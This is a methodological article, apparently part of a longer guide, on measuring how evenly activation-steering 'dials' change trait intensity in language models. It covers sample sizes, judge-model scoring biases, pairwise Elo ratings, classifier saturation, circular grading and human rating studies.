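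Changing the texts used to build the vector is unlikely to make its effect consistent across questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors from seven types of prompt, and the effect varied widely between questions for all seven.

A tester needs three separate sets of prompts: one for building the vector, one for calibration (choosing the layer, range and settings) and one for the final test. *How Far Can You Steer?* split its sycophancy questions into sets of 900, 300 and 300. Across all its behaviors and models, the average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the calibration questions and 12.4 on the test questions.

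However, those test questions came from the same source as the others. When the study built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their effect in cases where it was clear to begin with. The final test should therefore include unfamiliar topics and kinds of writing, as the 50 held-out prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) do.

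### Holding everything else fixed

The system prompt, requested length, token limit and decoding method should be the same at every dial setting. Otherwise, a longer answer might score as warmer just because it has room for more kind remarks.

The decoding temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, and it should match what users will get. Lowering it to zero removes the random variation between answers, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless zero is the temperature of interest. Suppose the probability of answering "true" varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of questions. At temperature zero, every probability above 50% becomes 100% and every one below becomes 0%, which triples the variance between questions. Similarly, if turning up the dial raised a prompt's chance of a warm reply from 45 to 55%, the prompt would appear to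 jump from cold to warm.

When answers hit the token limit, *How Far Can You Steer?* reran them with a limit of 4,096 tokens and excluded 12 of 288 comparisons because an answer still had not ended. All 12 came from one model, under only two kinds of steering. A dial test should count such answers as failures at the setting where they occur, although excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to compare finished answers.

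### How many texts each setting needs

Suppose intensity scores at one setting have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tester wants to detect a 5-point difference between adjacent settings. The standard choice is a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. With different prompts at the two settings, the number of texts per setting is

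n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250

Using the same prompts at both settings removes much of the noise, because a prompt that invites warmth tends to score high at both. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is 2 × 20² × (1 − 0.5) = 400, and

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 400 / 5² ≈ 125

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an easy mistake with this discount. Some calculators omit the initial factor of 2 from their formula, so multiplying their output by (1 − 0.5) would give about 63 prompts here, half the number needed.

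Drawing several answers per prompt reduces the random part of the variation, but it can't remove real differences in how prompts respond. If 100 of the 400 units of variance come from such differences and 300 from random sampling, the variance with K answers per prompt at each setting is 100 + 300/K.

| Answers per prompt at each setting | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed | 125 | 78 | 55 | 41 |
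| Texts per setting | 125 | 156 | 220 | 410 |

With a fixed budget, new prompts are therefore more useful than repeats. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, 13 repeats of a task gave only about as much information as one to five independent tasks, depending on the model and outcome. Some repeats are still needed to distinguish a prompt that gives mildly warm answers from one that alternates between warm and cold. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sampled three answers to each of 40 questions to build its vectors. Three answers per prompt is also sensible for a dial test, but 40 prompts would be too few under the assumptions above.

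The 80% applies to one pair of settings. A sweep with nine settings has eight adjacent pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference in all eight would be only 17%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. A stretch that looks flat with 125 prompts could still be rising by a few points per step.

### Calm and storm as starting points

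The same setting can have different effects depending on the text that precedes it. Wei, Cayley and colleagues tested this in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), for an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. Their steering vector moves the prose between calm and storm. They tried eight strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5 of the activation norm, at each of the model's 28 layers. For each of the 224 combinations, they steered five calm and five stormy passages in both directions, producing 4,480 continuations.

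A probe, a simple model that estimates storminess from the activations, scored the continuations. It was trained on the artist's ratings of the novella's paragraphs. Calm passages were easy to make stormy, but the reverse was harder. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, although those settings also made the text less coherent.

With only five passages per condition, a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 would give the average score a standard error of about 9 points. The general asymmetry is more believable than the result for any single combination, but it comes from one small model and one story. The installation's prompt names *Typhoon*, which may itself favor storms. Still, the log-odds account predicts some dependence on the starting text, because earlier text shifts the response curve sideways.

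A dial should be tested from different starting texts. For warmth, the tester could put a cold, neutral or warm exchange before the same request and run the full sweep after each. If setting 4 scores 35 after the cold exchange and 65 after the warm one, that setting does not correspond to one level of warmth. The tester could also change the setting during a conversation, once upward and once downward, and compare the scores at settings reached from both directions.

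### Long outputs and conversations

Wei and colleagues also had the model continue its own text for up to 8,464 passages while the target followed the artist's ratings of the novella. For each target, one method used the layer and strength that had come closest to it in the single-passage test. This method's scores correlated with the target at 0.80, compared with 0.36 for written instructions, so short tests were a useful guide to long runs.

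Generating eight steered candidates at each step and keeping the closest raised the correlation to 0.96, but that figure is inflated because the same probe chose and scored the passages. The correlation was 0.88 when the artist rated a shuffled sample without context.

Li and colleagues, however, argue that a fixed vector loses its effect over a long output because the activations drift into regions where a different direction would work better. In their tests, a standard vector raised average multiple-choice accuracy on Llama 2 from 52 to 62% but barely changed a judge's ratings of open-ended answers (2.20 to 2.23). This is consistent with a fading effect, though the two tests also covered different traits.

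Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it toward honesty or compassion. Steering with a fixed coefficient maintained honesty for five turns and compassion for ten. But it made the model repeat itself more than two methods that adjusted the steering strength at each token, and coherence declined over the ten-turn conversations. Small changes in the coefficient or layer also made its performance much worse.

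These conversations used strengths chosen from single-turn tests, so they don't show whether settings across the whole dial keep their order and spacing over time. To check that, a tester can run a low, a middle and a high setting for ten turns and score each turn. For long documents, scoring the opening and closing sections separately would reveal a trait that fades.

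## Scoring intensity by machine: language-model judges and trait classifiers

A sweep with nine settings, 125 prompts and three answers per prompt produces 3,375 texts, more than most researchers can ask people to rate. Judge models and trait classifiers (models trained to estimate the probability that a text shows a trait) can score them all cheaply. But their errors can change the shape of the response curve as well as its height, so an even dial may look uneven, or the reverse.

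### Scoring one text at a time

In direct scoring, a judge model reads one text and gives it a number. The prompt includes a rubric that defines the trait and explains the scale. A rubric for warmth might describe 0 as cold, 50 as polite but neutral and 100 as openly affectionate. Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, while many studies of steering vectors use 0 to 100.

Several of those studies take their scoring method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). As Jin and colleagues describe it, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the trait and the coherence of each answer separately. Instead of using the one number the judge writes, the researchers average all the numbers it could have written, weighted by their probabilities:

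score = Σ s × p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the judge's answer is the number s. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar average over the whole numbers from 0 to 100 to make its trait scores more stable.

The averaging matters for a dial test because judges tend to output round numbers. In this invented example, the judge assigns probability to both 60 and 70, and each step of the dial shifts those probabilities a little.

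| Dial setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "60" | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of "70" | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Most probable score | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Average score | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 |

For the same texts, the average rises by 2 points at every step, while the most probable score stays flat, jumps by 10 points and stays flat again.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had stated a preference. The average identified the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most probable scores often tied. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs, and a scale from 1 to 99 did not reduce the ties. The average was right in more than 70% of those tied pairs, so the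 probabilities held information missing from the most probable score. The test concerned overall answer quality, but the same should apply to the intensity of a trait.

Asking the judge for an explanation before the score can remove much of this information. With explanations, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge had usually settled on a score by the end of its explanation. Averages taken without explanations were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Testers whose judge always reasons first, or whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, can instead score each text several times and average the results. A single score is a poor substitute because repeated scores often differ. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response, and at least one in five ratings differed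 from the most frequent one.

There is some evidence that language-model judges work for steered text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues validated GPT-4.1-mini against human ratings. The 2026 study used a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, and had both models score the same steered answers for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges produced response curves of similar shape, which matters most for testing a dial. However, the comparison was only qualitative, and two judges can have the same fault.

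### Favorite numbers and the choice of scale

Judge models score much more coarsely than a 0–100 scale allows. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score 15,406 answers using several scoring formats. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

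Even 37 values overstates the precision, because a judge might use some of them only once. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally common levels would produce the same number of ties. If two randomly chosen answers have a 10% chance of getting the same score, the scale is equivalent to 1/0.10 = 10 levels. By this measure and a related one, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the 1–5 scale to 3 to 4. The finer scale is therefore two to three times as precise, although it has about twenty times as many available values. These judges always gave their most probable score, and averaging over token probabilities would make the scores more continuous.

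Some judges use even fewer levels. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded law essays on a scale with half points. On the 15 grades the study compared across graders, it gave only 3.5 or 7.5, even though its written comments were sensible. If a judge like this scored a perfectly even warmth dial, the scores would jump from low to high instead of rising gradually.

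The rubric can have the same effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used a five-point sycophancy scale but described only three of the points. Across four judges, at most 3.3% of the votes were 2s or 4s. A tester who wants intermediate scores should describe the intermediate levels too.

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured a judge's bias toward particular numbers separately from the texts. They prompted the judge for random numbers and recorded the probability of each one. On a scale from 0 to 10, an unbiased judge would give each number a probability of 9.1%. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 30%, the full correction would divide the probability of 7 by 3.3 whenever the judge scored a real text, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 100%. They tuned the strength of the correction on examples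 with known scores.

The correction's benefit depended heavily on the judge and the task. For rating how similar two sentences are, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's rank correlation with human scores from 0.07 to 0.47 but barely changed Qwen2.5-14B's, which was already 0.82. For rating how helpful an answer is, it brought little improvement overall. The numbers the judges were biased toward also varied with the scale, so a correction measured for one rubric may not work for another.

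Changing only the range of the scale can also change the verdict. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade identical answers on 13 numeric scales and converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100. When they replaced a 0–5 scale with a 0–100 scale, 24% of the scores for following instructions moved by more than 10 points. Odd ranges distorted the scores far more. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0, which converts to 80, in 58.5% of cases, although it usually gave full marks on the 0–5 scale.

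Researchers are unlikely to rate warmth from 6.2 to 7.2, but the same cause can affect ordinary scales, because a judge can use a number it often gives near the top of the scale as if it were the maximum. Telling the judge to give the maximum to an excellent answer almost removed the problem for mathematics. It helped much less for open-ended questions, where 72% of scores still moved by more than 10 points. Stronger judges' scores generally moved less. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 13% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, as did 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

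The evidence on which scale to choose is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale. In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges gave the same score to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point scale, but to only 13% on a ten-point scale. But exact agreement is bound to fall as levels are added, and the spread of scores relative to the scale's length rose only from 0.073 to 0.088. Small differences between neighboring settings matter in a dial test, so a scale of 0–10 or 0–100 with probability averaging is a reasonable choice. The tester should describe both ends of the scale and use the same scale throughout the sweep.

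### Direction, examples and length

A language-model judge should rate a text the same way when the scale's numbers are reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by making 1 the best score and 5 the worst while keeping the descriptions the same. They also repeated the original test, since a judge's scores can vary even when nothing has changed. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its original score 98% of the time on the unchanged scale but gave the equivalent score only 81% of the time on the reversed one. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%, so most of its disagreement on the reversed scale was ordinary noise.

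Seven judges took five tests each, and reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 cases. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each text in both directions and averaging the results. If a text gets 4 on the normal scale and 3 on the reversed one, the reversed score converts to 6 − 3 = 3, and the average is 3.5. This doubles the number of scores the judge must produce, so a tester might first try it on a small sample.

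*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing the score attached to a reference answer in the judge's prompt substantially altered the distribution of scores, while changing the order of the rubric or the labels of its levels usually left the overall distribution intact. Any scored example should therefore be identical for every text in the sweep.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists a preference for longer text among the known biases of judge models. If turning up warmth also makes answers longer, a judge with this bias will exaggerate the dial's effect. To adjust for length, the tester can fit the scores to both the dial setting and the logarithm of the word count, much as Gondara and colleagues did when they compared trained models. But if the extra words make the answer warmer, this adjustment removes some of the real effect, so comparing the adjusted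 and unadjusted curves is safer than reporting only the adjusted one.

### When the judge runs out of scale

Automated judges often underuse part of the scale, but which part varies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people gave 25% of their ratings to the top two levels, while none of five related automated judges used those levels more than 9.3% of the time for any quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* instead found inflated scores crowded near the top. Other studies have found scores pulled toward the middle, so no general correction can fix all of these problems.

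The effect of compressed scores on a dial test depends on where the compression occurs. If a judge squeezes 0–100 into 20–80, every step shrinks by the same proportion, so an even dial still looks even, although its calibration looks worse. If the judge gives about 95 to everything above a certain intensity, the scores show a dead zone there.

*PERSONA* (2026) steered a model toward ten personality traits at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the answers from 0 to 100. For one trait, GPT-4.1-mini's average scores were 54.8, 96.1, 96.6 and 95.5. The paper describes the increases as monotonic, but this series is almost flat from 0 onward and dips slightly at the end. The answers may have stopped getting stronger, or the judge may have had no room left to score them higher.

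A tester can distinguish these explanations by showing the judge pairs of answers, one from coefficient 1 and one from coefficient 2, and asking which is more intense. If the judge picks the coefficient 2 answer 80% of the time, the texts differ and the rating scale missed the difference. If it picks each about half the time, the dead zone is probably real, at least as far as this judge can detect.

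### Comparing two texts at a time

In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two texts and picks the one that shows more of the trait. Because the judge doesn't assign numbers, the result can't be distorted by a habit of overusing certain scores or bunching them near the top of the scale. A statistical model then turns the choices into a score for each text.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each text i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

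P(judge picks i over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is the logistic function again, now applied to the difference between two texts. The Elo system, which chess players use, has the same formula in different units:

P(judge picks i over j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

where R is a text's rating. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. The judge should therefore pick the higher-rated text as more intense 64% of the time.

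| Elo gap | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the higher-rated text | 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

Elo adjusts the ratings after every comparison. Suppose that a text rated 1400 beats one rated 1500. The lower-rated text had a 36% chance of winning, so with a typical step size of 32 it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and its opponent loses 20. If the favorite had won, it would have gained only about 12 points and its opponent would have lost 12. Because the final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results at once is usually better for a fixed set of texts.

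Only the gaps between Elo ratings have meaning. Adding 500 points to every text's rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating of 1500 doesn't indicate how warm a text is until someone ties it to example texts. The gaps also depend on the judge. A careless judge, who picks the warmer text only slightly more than half the time, produces smaller gaps than a consistent judge does from the same texts. If one text wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of its lead. An Elo gap therefore measures how reliably a judge can tell two texts apart, which may differ from how large the difference feels to a reader.

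### The rating library of Zhou and colleagues

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced this approach for testing smooth control. They used ten control levels and five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. For every attribute except conciseness, GPT-4 chose the more intense of two texts, and an Elo algorithm turned its choices into ratings.

Comparing every pair would be impractical, since 300 texts alone make 44,850 pairs. The researchers therefore built a library of 300 texts for which they could make many comparisons. They then rated each new text by comparing it with library texts that had similar ratings, updating its estimated rating as the results came in.

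Close matches are more informative because their outcome is uncertain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win. This is 0.25 for evenly matched texts but only 0.08 for texts rated 400 points apart, so the lopsided comparison gives about a third as much information. In a simulation with known ratings, combining the library with close matching achieved a similar error to other strategies with as few as one-third of the comparisons.

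The library also shows what the ratings mean. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is rated near 860, "I'm quite upset about this" near 1572 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2134. The ten levels are about 140 points apart, so GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two texts from neighboring levels about 69% of the time.

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues sampled pairs of texts with different rating gaps and asked people which text was more intense. The share of people who chose the higher-rated text closely followed the Elo curve. The match was worse with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This supports both the order and the spacing of GPT-4's ratings, at least on average, but doesn't establish that any individual rating is accurate.

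Newer judges have weakened the case for rating every text by comparison. In 2024, a judge's direct scores were often whole numbers with many ties, which comparisons avoided. Probability averaging now removes many of those ties with one call per text. Whether comparisons are still more accurate depends on the judge. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the better answer 90.5% of the time when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79% compared with 74%.

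A modern version could score the full sweep directly and use comparisons only for neighboring settings that look flat or reversed. It could also use the probability of each choice instead of only the winner, so that a 55% preference counts for less than a 95% one. The library needs new ratings whenever the judge changes, because a more consistent judge will widen the gaps between ratings.

### Order bias can create a false slope

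A serious weakness of comparisons is that judges may favor a text because of its position. Gondara and colleagues measured this by showing 500 pairs in both orders. They modeled each verdict, on a scale from −2 to +2, as a real preference q plus a bias b toward the first position. The verdict is q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, so averaging the two gives b, and half their difference gives q.

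Two of the three judges favored the second text (b = −0.33), and the third, Nemotron, favored the first (b = 0.89). When the two texts were identical, Nemotron called a tie only 42% of the time. In a tournament that always kept the original order, it chose the first of four answers in 67.5% of cases, although position was almost unrelated to quality.

Showing the judge each pair of texts in a fixed order could make a useless dial look smooth. Suppose a dial does nothing, but the tester always shows the higher setting second, and the judge picks the second text 60% of the time. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 Elo points. If the tester compares only neighboring settings, a sweep with nine settings has eight comparisons, and the scores will seem to rise smoothly by a total of 563 points.

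Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this slope. Randomizing the order removes it on average but adds noise. The judge should also never see the setting that produced a text.

### Why a classifier's probability is not an intensity

A trait classifier learns from texts with labels such as "warm" and "not warm". Its output is the probability that a text has the trait, which measures the classifier's confidence. "Thank you, that was kind" is only mildly warm, but a good classifier might give it 97% because it is clearly warm. A much more affectionate message can't score more than 3 points higher.

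The next table shows what this would do to a perfectly even dial. The classifier is invented, and its output follows an S-curve with its midpoint at a warmth of 30.

| Dial setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth as readers see it | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Classifier's probability of "warm" | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

The classifier's scores make equal steps look like two large jumps and a stretch with almost no change. This flattening near 0 or 100% is called saturation. The scores still put the settings in the right order, so a classifier can help detect reversals, but it measures spacing poorly. On a real dial, the tester can check for saturation by comparing the classifier's curve with human ratings of the same texts.

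Converting the probability to log-odds removes the ceiling, but the result still measures the evidence that a trait is present rather than the trait's strength. Suppose a classifier starts at even odds, each mildly warm phrase triples the odds, and one passionate phrase multiplies them by 20. A text with five mild phrases then scores higher than a shorter text with one passionate phrase, because its odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1 (a probability of 99.6%) rather than 20 to 1 (95%).

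Training on graded ratings instead of yes/no labels avoids much of this problem because the model then predicts a number on the raters' scale. It may still be inaccurate near the ends of the scale, where there are often few examples.

### Correcting the scores of a probe

A probe estimates the trait from a model's activations, which takes very little compute, but its output may need correcting before it can be used as an intensity score. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the emotions in short stories from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and averaged the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations as it read the stories, before it saw any question about emotions.

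The typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predictions were systematically biased. The researchers largely corrected the bias with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. The method assumes nothing else about the curve's shape, so it can undo both saturation and compression as long as some signal remains.

Suppose probe outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 correspond to reference scores of 5, 20, 15, 40 and 80. The third score is lower than the second, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 17.5, and leaves the others unchanged. A later text with a probe output of 0.4 gets a score of 40.

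The correction makes scores rise with the probe's output, not with the dial's setting, so a large reversal in the dial will still be visible, although the flat segment at 17.5 could hide a small one. More importantly, the corrected scores can only be as good as the reference. In *Stories in Space*, the reference was the model's own ratings, so the corrected probe predicted Llama's own rating of a story. A tester who wants to measure how intense the text seems to people needs to fit the curve to human ratings of texts outside the final test.

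### Counting words and giving the model a questionnaire

Some attributes can be scored without a judge. Zhou and colleagues scored conciseness by counting words, which is exact, is easy to repeat and takes little compute. The difficulty is choosing a count that matches the attribute. An answer that stops halfway has few words but isn't usefully concise, and counting exclamation marks would measure only one way of sounding enthusiastic. Simple counts are still a good check on a judge. If the judge's warmth scores rise with the word count but the counts of endearments and thanks do not, the tester should read the texts.

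For personality traits, researchers often have the steered model answer a questionnaire. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses sets of 1,000 yes/no questions per trait and reports the share of answers that match the trait. *Profile-LLM* (2025) uses TRAIT, a test with 8,000 questions about how to respond to specific situations. Each question has two options typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. The score is the share of high-trait choices. The researchers also reword the questions to check whether the answers stay the same.

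These scores measure how widely a trait applies, which can differ from its intensity. A model that agrees with 90% of mildly extraverted statements scores higher than one that agrees strongly with 60%. In TRAIT, both high-trait options count equally, so switching from the milder to the stronger one doesn't change the score. A model's answers can also describe it as warm even though it writes cold emails. Questionnaires are useful for testing whether a dial affects the model's choices, but they can't replace scoring the text that users will read.

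### Grading a dial with the instrument that built it

A dial can look perfect if the same instrument both controls it and grades it. The simplest case is a linear probe that reads the activations at the steered layer. If θ is the probe's list of weights, its score after steering is

θ · (h + αv) = θ · h + α(θ · v)

In the two-number example from the first section, h = (2, 3) and v = (4, −2). With θ = (1, −1), the score is −1 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 1. The score rises in a straight line with α, regardless of how the text changes.

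*Stories in Space* found a case in which such a score would have been misleading. When the researchers steered one layer along a probe's direction, the effect appeared at that layer but vanished within a few layers, and the model's ratings did not change. Steering several consecutive layers made the effect last. One solution is to generate the text with steering, then have an unsteered model read it and apply the probe to that model's activations. But the probe is still not an independent check if the tester also used it to choose the settings.

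The clearest experiment on circular grading comes from image generation. In *ScoreDial*, Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate images with an exact level of a visual attribute, such as how slip-resistant a tire tread or how translucent a bar of soap looks. They trained a regressor, a model that predicts a number, on 100 to 479 images that people had rated. While the system generates an image, it repeatedly compares the regressor's score with the requested level and adjusts the image to reduce the difference.

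An older technique, MPGD-flow, also uses the regressor to guide the image. ScoreDial also trains the generator on what each requested level looks like. To check whether the attribute had really changed, the researchers built an independent auditor from the same human ratings but a different vision model, and never used it to generate images or choose settings. The table shows the average error measured by the guiding regressor, then the change in the auditor's score when the request rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

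| | Error, MPGD-flow | Error, ScoreDial | Auditor's change, MPGD-flow | Auditor's change, ScoreDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tire | 0.003 | 0.013 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Interior | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Food | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Soap | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

According to the regressor, both methods hit their targets and MPGD-flow was more accurate for tires, but the auditor's scores showed no increase in slip resistance for MPGD-flow's tires. People's judgments matched the auditor's scores. When they saw both methods' images in order of the requested level, they chose ScoreDial's as the clearer progression in 95% of judgments for tires and 97% for soap.

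This is probably because many small changes to an image can raise a regressor's score, but only some of them alter what people see. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the extra training from their own system. The error under the guiding regressor stayed at or below about 0.015, but the change measured by the auditor fell by more than half for every attribute. Low error was therefore not sufficient evidence that the attribute had changed.

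Text dials rarely adjust each answer to get a particular score from a judge, so the problem is usually milder. It still arises when researchers use the same judge to choose the layer, coefficient and other settings and to run the final test. Jin and colleagues tested their dial on new questions, but that doesn't correct for biases in how GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, so when the dial hit a sycophancy target, it matched sycophancy as measured by that model.

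Judges may also favor their own writing. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models whose traits the study measured. The researchers recognized this risk, so they used answers from a third model when they compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Zhou and colleagues likewise caution that GPT-4's high scores for relevance might be partly due to GPT-4 being the judge.

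To apply ScoreDial's approach to text, a tester can keep one judge out of the dial's development. That judge should come from a different company and, ideally, use a different method, such as comparisons if the development judge gave direct scores. The two sets of scores don't need to match exactly, but a reversal or dead zone that appears under only one judge probably comes from the scoring. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges often share biases such as a preference for longer text. In ScoreDial, the auditor's verdict was persuasive largely because people confirmed it.

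## Asking people how strong the behavior is

A trait score is useful only if readers notice the trait, so a dial eventually needs human ratings. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2025), Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had 190 people rate text steered toward six emotions. The paper compares its coefficient to a fader that turns an emotion up or down.

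The researchers steered an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They built one vector per emotion from labeled Reddit comments and added it at every layer. They capped the coefficient at 0.35 because stronger steering often ruined the text in early trials. The 19 prompts ranged from comparing coffee and tea to writing a letter to one's parents. For each prompt, the model wrote one unsteered text, plus one text per emotion at each of seven coefficients, from 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05.

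Ten people rated the texts for each prompt. Each person read 48 texts in random order, which included the 42 steered texts and the unsteered text repeated six times, once for each emotion. They rated every text for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7 with steps of 0.1. Each average below covers 190 ratings of 19 texts. The first five rows show how strongly people perceived the emotion the researchers were steering toward.

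| Coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
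| Comprehensibility of the disgust texts | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |

Ratings for all five emotions ended higher than they started, so people noticed the steering, but the curves have different shapes. Disgust never fell, but most of its rise came between 0.10 and 0.25. Anger dipped at 0.15 and again at the last step. Joy started at 2.57 because the model's ordinary writing is fairly cheerful, and it dropped by 0.80 at the end.

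Diallo and colleagues recommend moderate steering, at a coefficient of about 0.15, because the text stays clear up to that point. But at 0.15, disgust had gained only 1.23 of the 4.11 points it would eventually gain. Over the last two steps, disgust rose by 0.32 points while comprehensibility fell by 1.89.

### The dial that failed

The surprise dial did not work. Average ratings of surprise fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the strongest setting. A shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause, since surprise had 5,839 labeled comments, while fear, which responded strongly to steering, had only 814.

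The vector did change the text. As its coefficient rose to 0.35, perceived joy fell from 2.54 to 0.90, ratings of the other four emotions also fell, and comprehensibility dropped steeply. The dial seems to have made the writing flatter and harder to follow without making it express more surprise. An automatic classifier also found almost no change in surprise, so insensitive raters probably don't explain the result.

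The coefficient's effect on surprise ratings was still statistically significant (p < 0.001). The test only detects whether the average ratings differ between settings, and with this many ratings, a small difference in either direction is enough to be significant. A significant effect therefore doesn't show that a dial works.

### Spill into other emotions

People rated every text for all six emotions, so the study also shows which other emotions each dial changed. These are the average ratings at a coefficient of 0.25, with the unsteered text for comparison.

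| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered text | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 2.48 |
| Steered toward anger | 2.95 | 2.57 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| Steered toward disgust | 2.97 | 4.54 | 1.76 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| Steered toward fear | 1.57 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 2.17 | 0.41 |

The disgust dial produced as much anger as the anger dial did. The two were also nearly tied at 0.20, with ratings of 2.32 and 2.34. Someone who turned up anger would get almost as much disgust, and a tester who asked only about anger would miss the disgust.

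Angry texts written by people often sound disgusted too, so requiring zero spill is too strict. A tester could have the same raters score angry human-written texts for disgust, then check whether the steered texts score higher.

Users notice spill in working tools too. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 people revised drafts using sliders such as "Formality" and "Urgency". On a scale from 1 to 7, their median agreement was 5 that the text changed as expected and 4.5 that the sliders changed only what their labels described. The second rating was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4.

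### One rater is not enough

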